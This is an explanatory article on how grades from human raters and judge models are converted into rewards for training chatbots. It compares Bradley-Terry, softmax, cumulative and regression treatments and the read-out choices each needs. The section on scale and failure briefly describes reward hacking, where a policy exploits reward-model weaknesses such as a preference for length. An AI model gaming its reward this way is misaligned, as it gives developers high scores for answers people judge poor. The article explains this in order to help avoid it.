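# Ordinal models for learning rewards from human grades

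## How grades become a reward

Ordinal models are statistical models for labels that have an order but no agreed spacing, such as "poor", "fair" and "good". Economists, psychologists and medical statisticians have long fitted them to survey answers and symptom ratings. AI developers now collect similar data by having people or other AI models grade a chatbot's answers, and they use the grades to train it. To do this, they have to turn a label like "good" or "slightly better" into a number. There are several ways to do so, each with its own assumptions.

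### The reward model and the policy

The model that produces the answers is the *policy*. During training, it generates far more new answers than people could read, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements and fit a second model, the *reward model*, to them. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward, meant to reflect how good people judge the answer to be.

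Developers usually build the reward model from a language model. In the standard construction, which Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the developer keeps the body of the language model and adds a small linear layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. For the chat models that *Llama 2* (2023) describes, Meta started the reward model from a version of the chat model, because a reward model that had less knowledge than the chat model might favour invented facts.

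Training the policy is then a loop. The policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Meta's version for Llama 2 maximises the average of

reward(answer) − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Meta used a β of 0.01 for its smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones.

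*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a simpler use of the reward. Meta had the policy write typically 10 to 30 answers to a prompt, kept the one with the highest reward, and trained the model to imitate the selected answers. This selection uses only the order of the rewards. The Llama 2 objective also uses their sizes, since a gain of 2 can offset more drift than a gain of 1.

Grades are unnecessary when a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that must pass tests. Many tasks have no such check. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engaging story, where creativity, pace and plot all matter but nobody can verify them by rule. A rater who has just read two long answers also usually knows more than which one is better, and a grade can record some of that extra information.

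### Grades of single answers and graded comparisons

Raters produce two kinds of data. For a *grade*, a rater gives one answer a label from a short ordered list. For a *graded comparison*, a rater judges which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and by how much.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), from NVIDIA, is a good public example of grading single answers. At least three raters marked each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Two more joined when the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. The finished dataset has 10,681 prompts with two answers each.

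*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) adds graded comparisons of the same answers. Its labels run from −3 (the first answer is much better) through −1 (slightly better) to +3 (the second is much better). Raters chose from six graded options or marked that neither answer was valid. The team left out a tie option to keep raters from staying neutral. A pair's final label can still be 0, because the team averaged the three most similar labels for each pair and rounded the result. For example, two votes of −1 and one of +1 average to about −0.33, which rounds to 0. About 22% of pairs received a 0, and the team left them out of training.

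That averaging step treats the distance from "slightly better" for one answer to "slightly better" for the other as equal to the distance from "slightly better" to "much better", since both are two units. The distances may be equal, but no rater said so, and the assumption enters the data before anyone trains a reward model.

HelpSteer3-Preference keeps the same options and averaging but is larger, with 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 raters. Labels for the general, scientific and coding comparisons, which came through the vendor Scale AI, cluster around "better" on either side. Labels for the multilingual comparisons, which came through another vendor, Translated, cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors differ in how forthright they train raters to be, but add that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the answers differed less in quality.

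Meta's raters must also pick a winner. For Llama 2, they then labeled it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure", and Meta gathered about 1.4 million such comparisons. For Llama 3, the lowest label became "marginally better", and Meta trained only on pairs from the top two levels. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic had done something similar in 2022, when it recorded the strength of each preference, dropped the weakest, and treated the rest as binary comparisons of equal weight. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that throwing out near-ties loses samples and that merging "better" with "slightly better" loses information.

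The datasets UltraFeedback and Nectar use OpenAI's GPT-4 in place of human raters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a closer imitation of human labelling, in which judge models receive nearly the same written guideline as the human raters, along with up to eight worked examples. Some judges use very short scales. The judge prompt that Lambert reprints from the chat evaluation MT-Bench allows three verdicts: A, B or a tie. Meta had a Llama 3 model grade general English training examples on a three-point scale and coding examples on a two-point scale, and counted an example as high quality by this measure only if it got the top mark. Like a person's labels, a judge model's labels are ordered, but they don't fix the spacing between grades.

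Subtracting one answer's grade from another's gives a rough comparison, but it misses some preferences that raters express when they compare the answers directly. The HelpSteer2 answers carry both kinds of label, so the conversion can be checked. Grade differences and real comparisons agree closely overall, with a correlation of 0.90. Among pairs with equal helpfulness grades, however, raters still consistently preferred one answer 45.5% of the time.

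### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models learn from comparisons through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the *Bradley-Terry model* each answer has a reward r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is a logistic function of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose A has reward 2 and B has reward 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, and the model predicts that A wins about 73% of comparisons. It predicts an even split if the rewards are equal, and that A wins about 88% if the difference is 2.

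To fit the model, a developer adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log P(winner preferred to loser) over the dataset. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so a surprising choice changes the rewards more than an expected one.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to both leaves every prediction unchanged. The amount added can even vary from prompt to prompt, because raters only compare answers to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues conclude in the HelpSteer2 paper that an answer with reward 4 to one prompt need not be better than an answer with reward 2 to another. They argue that a model trained to predict the grades themselves does allow such comparisons. That seems right only to the extent that raters mean the same thing by a 4 on an easy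 prompt and on a hard one.

The formula also can't distinguish "slightly better" from "much better". A developer with graded comparisons can discard the strength, as Anthropic did, or change the loss to use it, for instance by adding a margin for stronger preferences or using soft labels that represent degrees of confidence.

### Stevens's scale types

Psychologists have long asked what arithmetic can validly be done on a set of labels. The usual vocabulary for this question comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), written after a British committee had spent seven years failing to agree on whether anyone can measure a sensation. Stevens proposed classifying scales by the ways their labels can be changed and still do their job. A conclusion drawn from the labels is safe only if it still holds after any such change.

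| Scale | Rewriting that leaves it intact | Statistics that Stevens allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one exchange of labels | counts, the most common class, association between classes |
| Ordinal | any monotone transformation, meaning one that keeps the order | the above, with medians and percentiles |
| Interval | multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | the above, with means, standard deviations and ordinary correlations |

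Numbers on football shirts are nominal, the hardness of minerals is ordinal, and temperature in Celsius is interval. Stevens's fourth type, the ratio scale, is for quantities with a true zero, such as length. People rarely consider whether grades of answers form a ratio scale.

An answer graded 1 and 5 has the same mean as one graded 3 and 3. If the top grade is renamed 10, which keeps the order, the first answer has the higher mean. On an ordinal scale, the original tie therefore depended on how the grades were numbered. For an interval scale, Stevens required an operation for establishing that two differences are equal, and ordinary grading instructions contain none. Liu and colleagues come close to one by proposing to tell raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the first answer, which ties the label to a quantity with known spacing. This still depends on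 whether raters can estimate such a percentage.

Stevens was less strict than many who later cited him. He wrote that most scales in psychology were ordinal and that taking their means was improper, but he conceded that doing so often gave useful results. He noted that the size of the error depends on how unequal the steps on the scale are.

Statisticians went further and attacked the prohibitions themselves. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) collects the main objections. In a story by Frederic Lord, a professor is accused of selling first-year students football numbers that were too low. The numbers are only labels, yet averaging them is a sensible way to test the accusation. Louis Guttman argued in 1977 that data analysis needs no permission, only a loss function to minimise. His objection fits reward modelling well, because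 the developer chooses a loss function. Whether grades are "really" ordinal matters less than what a given loss assumes about them and whether that assumption does harm.

### One set of grades, three treatments

Suppose ten raters grade one answer from 1 to 5. One gives it a 2, two give it a 3, four give it a 4 and three give it a 5.

The *nominal treatment* regards the grades as five classes with no order. The reward model predicts a probability for each grade, and for this answer the best prediction is 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. Training the policy requires a single number, so the developer must add a *read-out*, a rule that turns this distribution into a reward. If the read-out is the probability of a 5, the reward is 0.3. If it is the average grade, the reward is 3.9, but this reintroduces the assumption that the grades are equally spaced.

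The *cardinal treatment* treats the grades as numbers. The reward model predicts a single number and is trained to minimize the squared distance to each grade, as in HelpSteer2. The mean grade, 3.9, minimizes this loss and serves directly as the reward.

The *ordinal treatment* uses the running totals: 0% of raters at or below 1, 10% at or below 2, 30% at or below 3 and 70% at or below 4. It assumes that the answer has a hidden quality, the *latent reward*, and that four *thresholds* divide the hidden scale into five grades. In the usual version, the cumulative model, the chance of a grade at or below k depends on threshold k minus the latent reward. Training estimates the thresholds, which all answers share, and a separate latent reward for each answer. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to graded comparisons, replacing the single reward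 with the difference between two rewards.

Stevens's test distinguishes the three models by relabeling the grades. Renaming the top grade 10 raises the cardinal reward from 3.9 to 5.4 but doesn't change the nominal probabilities or the ordinal thresholds. If the labels 2 and 5 are swapped, only the nominal model still fits as well as before, with the probabilities of those two labels swapped to match.

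### Scale, calibration and failure

A reward's *scale* is what one unit means and where zero lies. Under Bradley-Terry, one extra unit multiplies the odds of winning a comparison by about 2.7, and zero is arbitrary for each prompt. Under the cardinal treatment, one unit is one step between grades. For a latent reward, the unit depends on how much random variation the model assumes in the raters' judgements.

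The scale of the rewards affects training. Doubling every reward in the Llama 2 objective has the same effect as halving the penalty weight β, so the policy drifts further from its starting point. Meta standardised the rewards first, partly to keep them in balance with the penalty. Standardising shifts and stretches the whole scale uniformly, so it cannot correct uneven spacing between rewards.

*Calibration* is agreement between the probabilities a model predicts and the frequencies observed. If a reward model gives the favoured answer a 73% chance of winning in each of a thousand comparisons, the favoured answer should win about 730 of them. Similarly, if the model assigns a set of answers a 40% chance each of getting a 4, about 40% of their grades should be 4s. A model can rank answers well without being calibrated. For example, doubling all the rewards in a Bradley-Terry model leaves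 its rankings unchanged but raises the 73% to 88%, which is overconfident if 73% was right.

A *failure* is a case in which the reward goes up but the quality that people see does not. The extreme form is reward hacking, where the policy exploits a weakness in the reward model to get high scores for answers that people rate poorly. Some weaknesses come from patterns in the data. For example, longer answers tend to be more helpful, so a reward model may learn to reward length itself. Other weaknesses can arise even when raters make no mistakes. If the conversion from grades to rewards puts "good" and "excellent" almost side by side, the policy gains almost no reward for improving a good answer to an excellent one, even if the difference matters a lot to the raters.

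## Grades as unordered classes

The nominal treatment predicts a separate probability for each grade and ignores their order. The usual model is multinomial logistic regression, which machine-learning engineers call a softmax classifier. A language model already contains one, which it uses to predict each word. Developers who prompt a judge model to write a grade are therefore using the nominal treatment, often without having chosen it deliberately.

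### The classifier and its loss

For each answer the model computes K scores, s_1 to s_K, one per grade. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

P(grade k) = e^(s_k) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_K))

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one graded answer is −log P(the grade the rater gave).

That loss depends on only one of the K probabilities. Suppose a rater gave an answer a 4, and two models each put a probability of 0.3 on 4. The first puts the other 0.7 on 5, and the second puts it on 1. Both have a loss of 1.20, although the first model was wrong by one grade and the second by three. The correction is also the same size, because each training step lowers the score of a wrong grade in proportion to its probability. Squared error on the mean grade would be 0.49 for the first model and 4.41 for the second, since their means are 4.7 and 1.9.

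*TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025), a study of how to train judge models, treats the standard method's disregard for the order of grades as a flaw. The flaw matters less when data are plentiful. Expected cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies, so a classifier with enough examples will learn which kinds of answers often get a 5 and rarely a 1. But it has to learn this from the grades, whereas an ordinal model has the order built in.

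Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only K − 1 of the score functions are free, or four when there are five grades. If the last layer takes an internal state of 4,096 numbers as input, four functions need 4 × 4,097 = 16,388 parameters. A cumulative model needs 4,096 weights for the latent reward and four thresholds, or 4,100 parameters.

The extra functions let the classifier represent answers that divide raters. A joke in reply to a serious question might get both more 5s and more 1s, and the classifier can raise both scores at once. A cumulative model can't, because a higher latent reward makes 5s more likely and 1s less likely. The classifier's drawback is that neighbouring grades share little information. If the training set has few 2s, the classifier must learn which answers get a 2 mostly from those few examples. In a cumulative model, every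 grade helps to estimate the same latent reward.

### Choosing a read-out

The classifier predicts a probability for each grade, and the developer must choose a read-out, a rule for converting those probabilities into a reward. This choice can determine which of two answers gets the higher reward. Suppose the predicted probabilities for grades 1 to 5 are (0.4, 0, 0, 0, 0.6) for answer A and (0, 0, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1) for answer B.

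| Read-out | Answer A | Answer B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely grade (mode) | 5 | 4 | A |
| Median grade | 5 | 4 | A |
| Probability of a 5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | A |
| Probability of a 4 or 5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | B |
| Mean grade | 3.4 | 4.0 | B |
| Chance that a random grade for this answer beats one for the other | 0.54 | 0.40 | A |

A policy that maximises the most likely grade would learn to write answers like A, which most raters love and many hate, while one that maximises the mean grade would learn to write answers like B.

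The mean also assumes equally spaced grades, and here that assumption affects the result. If the top grade is worth v instead of 5, A scores 0.4 + 0.6v and B scores 3.5 + 0.1v, so A overtakes B once v exceeds 6.2. B's lead therefore depends on the step from 4 to 5 being less than 2.2 times as large as each of the other steps, and the classifier's training provides no information about the relative sizes of the steps.

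### Judge models that emit grade tokens

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and chooses each one using a softmax over its whole vocabulary. Developers who train a judge to write "4" minimise −log P("4"), which is the classifier's loss with the rest of the vocabulary as extra classes. The judge has probably learned from ordinary text that 4 lies between 3 and 5, but for a given P("4"), the loss is the same whether the remaining probability is on "5" or on "1".

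To recover a distribution over grades, a developer reads the probabilities of the digit tokens and rescales them to sum to 1. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, the developer also has to find which digit is the grade, because phrases like "Step 2" contain digits too. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) describes a procedure that looks first for the digit after "Score:". If a grade is missing from the 20 most likely tokens, the procedure gives it a probability of 0.00001.

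Many systems use only the digit the judge writes, which is usually the most likely one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares the most likely grade, or mode, with the mean of the judge's grade distribution. It tests four judge models on RewardBench and MT-Bench, where the judge must pick the answer that people preferred. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o graded single RewardBench answers from 1 to 9 without writing out any reasoning, using the mean raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0%. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%.

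Most of that gain seems to come from breaking ties. The mode gave both answers the same grade in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama, and the benchmark counts a tie as half right. On those tied pairs, the mean picked the right answer 72% and 69% of the time, which accounts for roughly 3.7 of GPT-4o's 4 points and 6.7 of Llama's 7.1. So the result is good evidence against discarding the distribution, but weak evidence that grades are evenly spaced. Comparing answers by the chance that a random grade for one beats a random grade for the other uses only the order of the grades, and it did about as well as the mean, at 87.8% and 78.9%.

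The chance that one answer gets a higher grade than another can't always be turned into a reward for each answer. For example, answer A might be equally likely to get a grade of 2, 4 or 9, answer B 1, 6 or 8, and answer C 3, 5 or 7. If the grades are drawn independently, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. Because these comparisons form a cycle, they can't be reproduced by giving each answer a single number.

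Asking judges to reason before grading often made the grades worse. After reasoning, a judge puts nearly all its probability on one digit, so the mean reflects little of its uncertainty. For Llama, accuracy on RewardBench using the mean grade was 72.7% with reasoning and 79.3% without.

Liu, James and colleagues (2026) later found in *JudgeMoE* that using the whole distribution usually beats using the single most likely grade, although the best range of grades to ask for varied between judges and datasets. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) describes an ordinal method that solves for the latent score and thresholds that would produce the judge's digit probabilities, then fits that score to human grades.

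### Training with distances between grades

Other researchers change the loss. Chiang and colleagues supplement the usual cross-entropy with the squared difference between the judge's mean grade and the correct grade. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on about 100,000 answers graded by GPT-4, and measured the correlation between its grades and reference grades on four test sets.

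With cross-entropy alone and ordinary decoding, the average Pearson correlation was 0.521. Switching the read-out to the mean raised it to 0.617, and adding the squared error to the training loss raised it to 0.650. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came without changing the training loss. Pearson's correlation treats the grades as evenly spaced, so it favours methods that do the same. But Spearman's correlation, which uses only ranks, shows the same pattern, with 0.512, 0.596 and 0.628.

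Squared error on the mean also has a flaw, because it can be zero when the judge gives the correct grade no probability. If the correct grade is 4 and the judge puts half its probability on 3 and half on 5, the mean is 4 and the error is zero. Keeping the cross-entropy term prevents this. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) describes a variant of the Number Token Loss that also prevents it. The variant measures how far the probability would have to move to reach the correct grade, which is one full grade in this example.

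Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Metric Distance to Discrete Autoregressive Language Models*, spread the target over nearby grades. For a correct grade of 5, their formula puts about 56% of the target on 5, 21% each on 4 and 6, and 1% each on 3 and 7. They add a term, with a weight of 0.1, that pulls the model towards this target. A Llama model trained on 21,000 examples went from 75.3% to 85.3% on RewardBench.

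That is a large gain, but it comes from single or limited runs, and softer targets can help even when they ignore distance. In a toy task of predicting points on a line, the full method cut the average error from 0.113 to 0.092, while a version that spread some of the target evenly over all the digits cut it to 0.099. Chung and colleagues didn't report that comparison for reward modelling.

Reinforcement learning raises the same issue, because a common reward for training judges is 1 for the exact grade and 0 for anything else. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) started from a Mistral judge trained by Chiang and colleagues' method, which had a correlation of 0.632 in these tests. Training with the all-or-nothing reward raised the correlation to 0.641. A reward based on the squared distance between the written grade and the correct one did no better, at 0.634. Computing the reward from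 the judge's full distribution, and adjusting the training algorithm to match, raised the correlation to 0.679.

Their explanation is that many of the judge's attempts already ended in the correct digit. These attempts all got the same reward, whether the judge had given that digit a probability of 0.8 or 0.9. The distance between grades added little by itself in this experiment.

All these losses give the grades numerical positions, so they partly treat the grades as cardinal. The simplest cardinal treatment is squared-error regression.

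### The Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model

One can also keep the softmax over digits and train it using only the digits' order. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with ordinary comparisons, which record only which of two answers a rater preferred.

Their model reads a prompt, an answer and a set of criteria, followed by the word "Score:". It takes the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "9" at that point and rescales them to sum to 1. After doing this for both answers in a pair, it computes the chance that the preferred answer would get the higher grade if each grade were an independent draw:

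P(win) = sum over grades s of P(preferred answer gets s) × P(other answer gets less than s)

The loss is −log P(win). In the earlier example, if the rater preferred A, P(win) is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and the loss is 0.62. If the rater preferred B, P(win) is 0.40 and the loss is 0.92. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case of this approach where the grades are continuous and their difference follows a logistic distribution.

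P(win) counts only strict wins. If the model assigns all its probability to a grade of 7 for both answers, P(win) is zero and the loss is infinite, even if the rater could barely tell them apart. Bradley-Terry would give equal answers a 50% chance each, and counting a tie as half a win would do the same here.

The loss doesn't depend on the spacing between grades, since it would be the same if the nine grades had any other increasing labels. But Chen and colleagues then use the mean as the reward, and the mean does depend on the spacing. As a result, the training loss can be lower if raters preferred A to B than if they preferred B to A, even though B has the higher mean and so the higher reward. If the grades are certain, the loss is also the same for 9 against 1 as for 5 against 4, because P(win) is 1 in both cases, but the means differ by 8 in the first case and by 1 in the second.

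To tie the digits to absolute quality, Chen and colleagues label each answer "bad", "normal" or "good" and assign these labels to grades 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. The simplest version counts a win only when both grades fall in the ranges for their labels. When a good answer is compared with a bad one, every grade from 7 to 9 beats every grade from 1 to 3, so the model gains nothing by moving probability from 7 to 9. They fix this with *region flooding*, which widens the set of grade pairs that count from a square block to a triangle, so the model again gains by pushing the two answers further apart. Removing region flooding lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 2.9 points across the five tasks of a benchmark with checkable answers.

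The 32-billion-parameter version averages 74.2% over four benchmarks, against 71.3% for GPT-4o, the best earlier model in the comparison. That gap reflects differences in data and base model as well as the method. When Chen and colleagues trained the same model with the Bradley-Terry loss, it scored 1.1 to 2.1 points lower on each benchmark, and this difference is a fairer estimate of the new loss's effect.

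Adding the quality labels and region flooding had mixed results. Accuracy rose from 66.1% to 67.3% on the benchmark with checkable answers but fell from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench, and the overall average fell to 73.9%. Chen and colleagues suspect noise in the labels, which came mostly from GPT-4o. With labels from human experts on role-playing dialogues, a smaller model's average score rose from 68.1% to 70.2%.

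Plain classifiers trained on the same data, with "bad", "normal" and "good" as three classes, averaged only 54.3% when the most likely class was used. Assigning the classes values of 2, 5 and 8 and averaging them raised this to 70.6%, against 73.9% for the full method. As with the judge models, most of the difference came from the read-out.

The exact boundaries between the labels hardly mattered. With grades from 0 to 9 and uneven ranges, the average was 73.8%. This is reassuring about ranking, but the benchmarks only test whether better answers get higher rewards, not whether the step from 6 to 7 is as large as the step from 7 to 8.

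### Anderson's stereotype model

A classifier can also help to test whether the grades are ordered at all. In 1984 the statistician Anderson proposed the *stereotype model*, which Fernandez, Liu and Costilla (2019), in *A method for ordinal outcomes*, explain for psychiatric researchers. It keeps the softmax but builds every grade's score from one shared quantity r:

s_k = α_k + φ_k × r

Here r is a weighted sum of the answer's measured features, α_k sets how common grade k is, and φ_k is the grade's position on a scale from 0 for the lowest grade to 1 for the highest. When r rises, grades with a larger φ gain probability relative to grades with a smaller φ. The grades are in order if the φ values never decrease from one grade to the next. A researcher can impose that order or estimate the middle values without it.

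With five grades and ten features, the full classifier has 44 parameters and the stereotype model has 17. If a likelihood-ratio test shows that the classifier fits much better, one shared quantity isn't enough to explain the grades. The test needs at least two features, because with one feature the two models are the same unless the researcher imposes the order.

The fitted φ values also estimate the spacing between grades. Fernandez and colleagues used course feedback from 70 students, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and got values of 0, 0.252, 0.748, 0.946 and 1. The step from "disagree" to the neutral option was about nine times the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". If two neighbouring values are equal, the features don't distinguish those grades, and the researcher can merge them. The values depend on the features in the model, so they measure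 how well those features separate the grades, which may differ from how much raters care about each step.

In a second example, 1,600 pupils had scores on an eight-level scale of knowledge about tobacco. The first two levels were nearly indistinguishable from each other, as were the last four, so Fernandez and colleagues merged each group, leaving four levels. They compared three models using two standard measures that balance fit against the number of parameters. The stereotype model did best on one measure and the proportional odds model did best on the other, while the unordered classifier came last on both.

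A developer could run a similar check on a reward model by replacing its K separate scores with one reward and a φ for each grade. The standard test assumes fixed features, so if training also changes the body of the language model, comparing the two versions' losses on grades held back from training is safer. If the φ for grade 3 were clearly higher than the φ for grade 4, the developer would have reason to check how raters used those two grades before fitting a model that assumes their order.

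## Grades as numbers

The cardinal treatment uses the mean grade as the reward, which the model learns by squared-error regression. This is simple and often ranks answers as well as more elaborate methods. But the mean grade can put two answers in the wrong order, and collecting more grades doesn't correct the mistake.

### What squared error learns

Suppose the grades have the codes 1 to K, and the reward model predicts the number f(x) for answer x. If a rater gives the answer grade Y, the loss is (Y − f(x))². The average loss over all the raters who might grade this answer splits into two parts:

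E[(Y − f(x))²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − f(x))²

The variance measures how much raters disagree, and the model can't change it. The second part is zero when f(x) equals E[Y], the mean grade for that answer. With enough data, the model therefore learns the conditional mean, the average grade that raters give to answers like x.

The mean has another form that makes its assumptions easier to see:

E[Y] = 1 + P(Y > 1) + P(Y > 2) + … + P(Y > K − 1)

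For the answer with ten grades in the earlier example, this gives 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 3.9. Each probability has a weight of 1 because consecutive codes differ by 1.

The equal weights assume *equal spacing* between grades. Moving a tenth of the raters from 1 to 2 raises the reward by 0.1, and so does moving a tenth from 4 to 5. Showing that these improvements are worth the same takes evidence beyond the grades, such as what people would pay for each, or the tests of equal spacing that economists have devised for happiness surveys.

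The grade scale is also *bounded*. Suppose the thresholds on the latent scale are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and raters' judgements vary around the latent reward with a standard deviation of 1. Raising the latent reward from 3 to 4 raises the mean grade by 0.93. The next unit raises it by 0.69, and the one after that by only 0.31, because most raters already give a 5. A regression model that fits the grades well reproduces this flattening.

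Finally, squared error corresponds to a model with *constant noise*, in which grades follow a normal distribution around f(x) with the same variance for every answer. Grades on a five-point scale can't behave this way. An answer with a mean grade of 4.8 can have a variance of at most 0.76, while one with a mean of 3 can have a variance of 4. This error is less serious than it looks, because the derivation above didn't assume constant noise and the best prediction is still the mean. But learning is less efficient, because a grade for an answer that raters disagree about gets as much weight as a grade for one they agree about. Unequal spread causes more serious problems when combined with the bounded ends of the scale.

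### A better source with a lower mean grade

Take two policies, A and B, and the same evenly spaced thresholds. The quality of A's answers has a normal distribution with mean 4.0 and standard deviation 0.5. B's answers are better on average but much less consistent, with mean 4.3 and standard deviation 2. The normal distribution gives the share of answers in each grade:

| Policy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean grade |
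|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.157 | 0.683 | 0.159 | 4.00 |
| B | 0.081 | 0.103 | 0.161 | 0.195 | 0.460 | 3.85 |

B has the higher average quality but the lower mean grade. About 27% of its answers have a quality above 5.5 and would get at least a 6 if the scale continued. On an unlimited scale with the same steps, B's mean grade would be 4.3. Capping grades at 5 lowers this mean by 0.49, and the minimum grade of 1 raises it by only 0.04. A's answers rarely come near either end of the scale, so these limits barely change its mean grade.

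The ends of the scale and a difference in spread are enough to cause this reversal without any unequal spacing, though Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in a tutorial for psychologists, call unequal spacing the most important reason for errors of this kind.

The same arithmetic applies to two single answers, with the spread now standing for disagreement among raters.

Whether the reversal is a mistake depends on what the developer wants. Calling it an inversion means taking average latent quality as the goal. About 18% of B's answers get a 1 or a 2, against 0.1% of A's, so a developer who cares most about avoiding bad answers may want A to come first. B would have the higher mean if the step from 4 to 5 counted more than about 1.5 times as much as each of the others.

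### Liddell and Kruschke on ordinal data

Psychologists have made the most thorough case against treating grades as numbers. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) looked up every article in three leading psychology journals that mentioned "Likert", the usual name for scales running from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". All the articles that analysed ordinal data, 68 according to the workshop slides *Ordinal Models*, treated the labels as numbers.

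Liddell and Kruschke then worked out how the mean grade depends on both the average and the spread of the latent quality, and showed that it can lead to three kinds of error. The thresholds above can produce all of them:

| Error | Latent quality of the two groups | Mean grades |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm: equal groups look different | mean 4.3, SD 0.5; mean 4.3, SD 2 | 4.29; 3.85 |
| Miss: different groups look equal | mean 3.85, SD 0.5; mean 4.3, SD 2 | 3.85; 3.85 |
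| Inversion: the worse group looks better | mean 4.0, SD 0.5; mean 4.3, SD 2 | 4.00; 3.85 |

Liddell and Kruschke found the same errors in more complicated analyses, such as trends in a regression. Averaging several ordinal measurements didn't reduce the problem. Developers may therefore not be able to fix a crude scale by averaging grades for several attributes, since each attribute's mean can have the same bias. Liddell and Kruschke also point out that an analyst can't reliably detect these errors from the numerical results alone.

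Their main real data are star ratings of 36 films on Amazon. They fitted an *ordered probit* model, which is a cumulative model with normally distributed variation. All the films shared one set of thresholds, and each film had its own latent mean and standard deviation. Kruschke (2021) later published a detailed analysis of two of the films:

| Film | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Mean |
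|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 110 | 63 | 52 | 89 | 209 | 3.43 |
| Second | 71 | 43 | 92 | 147 | 190 | 3.63 |

A t test, the standard test for a difference between two means, shows a significantly higher rating for the second film. The ordered probit model gives nearly equal latent means and a much larger spread of opinion about the first film. The shares of 1s and 5s alone give roughly the same result. With the outer thresholds at 1.5 and 4.5, as in Kruschke's model, they imply a latent mean of about 3.8 and a standard deviation of about 2.8 for the first film, and about 3.7 and 2.0 for the second.

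Kruschke chose this pair to illustrate the point, and the estimates were still too uncertain to meet his own standard for declaring the means equal. He claims only that the ordered probit describes the ratings much better than a normal distribution of stars, not that it is the correct model. This caution matters for the first film because its high latent mean depends on the assumption that many of its 5-star reviewers would have rated it well above 5 if the scale had allowed it, and ratings on a five-star scale can't confirm this.

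A t test and an ordered probit model rank some pairs of films in opposite orders. In one example from *Ordinal Models*, the t test puts the first film's rating 0.14 standard deviations above the second's (95% interval 0.04 to 0.23), while the ordered probit model puts it 0.20 below (interval 0.09 to 0.31). According to the slides, the example is cherry-picked and the rate of such disagreements in practice is unknown.

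The blog post *Don't treat ordinal data as metric* (2018) ranks 30 films with two Bayesian models that differ only in whether they treat star ratings as ordinal or metric. The two rankings were quite different, and the metric model's normal curves fitted the ratings badly. Film ratings are a hard case, though, because they cluster at both ends of the scale. Grades from trained raters with written guidelines may have less of this problem.

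### Simulated evaluations of language systems

Treating grades as numbers can also waste data. *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data* (Howcroft and Rieser, 2021) estimates how much data this wastes when researchers use human ratings to compare text-generation systems.

Howcroft and Rieser fitted ordered probit models to ratings from earlier evaluations on tasks such as summarisation, conversation and restaurant descriptions. They used the fitted thresholds and variances to simulate experiments in which one system was better than another by a known amount, from a quarter of the average distance between thresholds up to the full distance. The simulations had 3 or 10 ratings per text and 50, 100 or 500 texts per system, with low, average or high variation among raters and texts. For each combination, they ran 100 experiments and counted how often an ordinal model and a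 linear model each detected the difference.

The ordinal model detected the difference between systems more often than the linear model in every setting. With 50 texts, it did about as well as the linear model with 100. Its advantage was greatest when ratings varied a lot and the difference between systems was small, which is common in real evaluations. In the data the study started from, 9 of 12 estimated differences were smaller than three quarters of a step between thresholds. To detect a difference of that size 80% of the time with 100 texts and three ratings per text, a researcher would need the ordinal model unless the ratings varied unusually little.

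The simulation favored the ordinal model, because Howcroft and Rieser generated the data from an ordered probit model. Every simulated difference was real, so the detection rates don't measure how often either method would report a difference between equal systems. The saving of half the texts is therefore best read as the gain a researcher gets if the ordinal model is right. That saving is also for significance tests, and a reward model that learns from thousands of different answers may gain more or less.

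### Regression against Bradley-Terry

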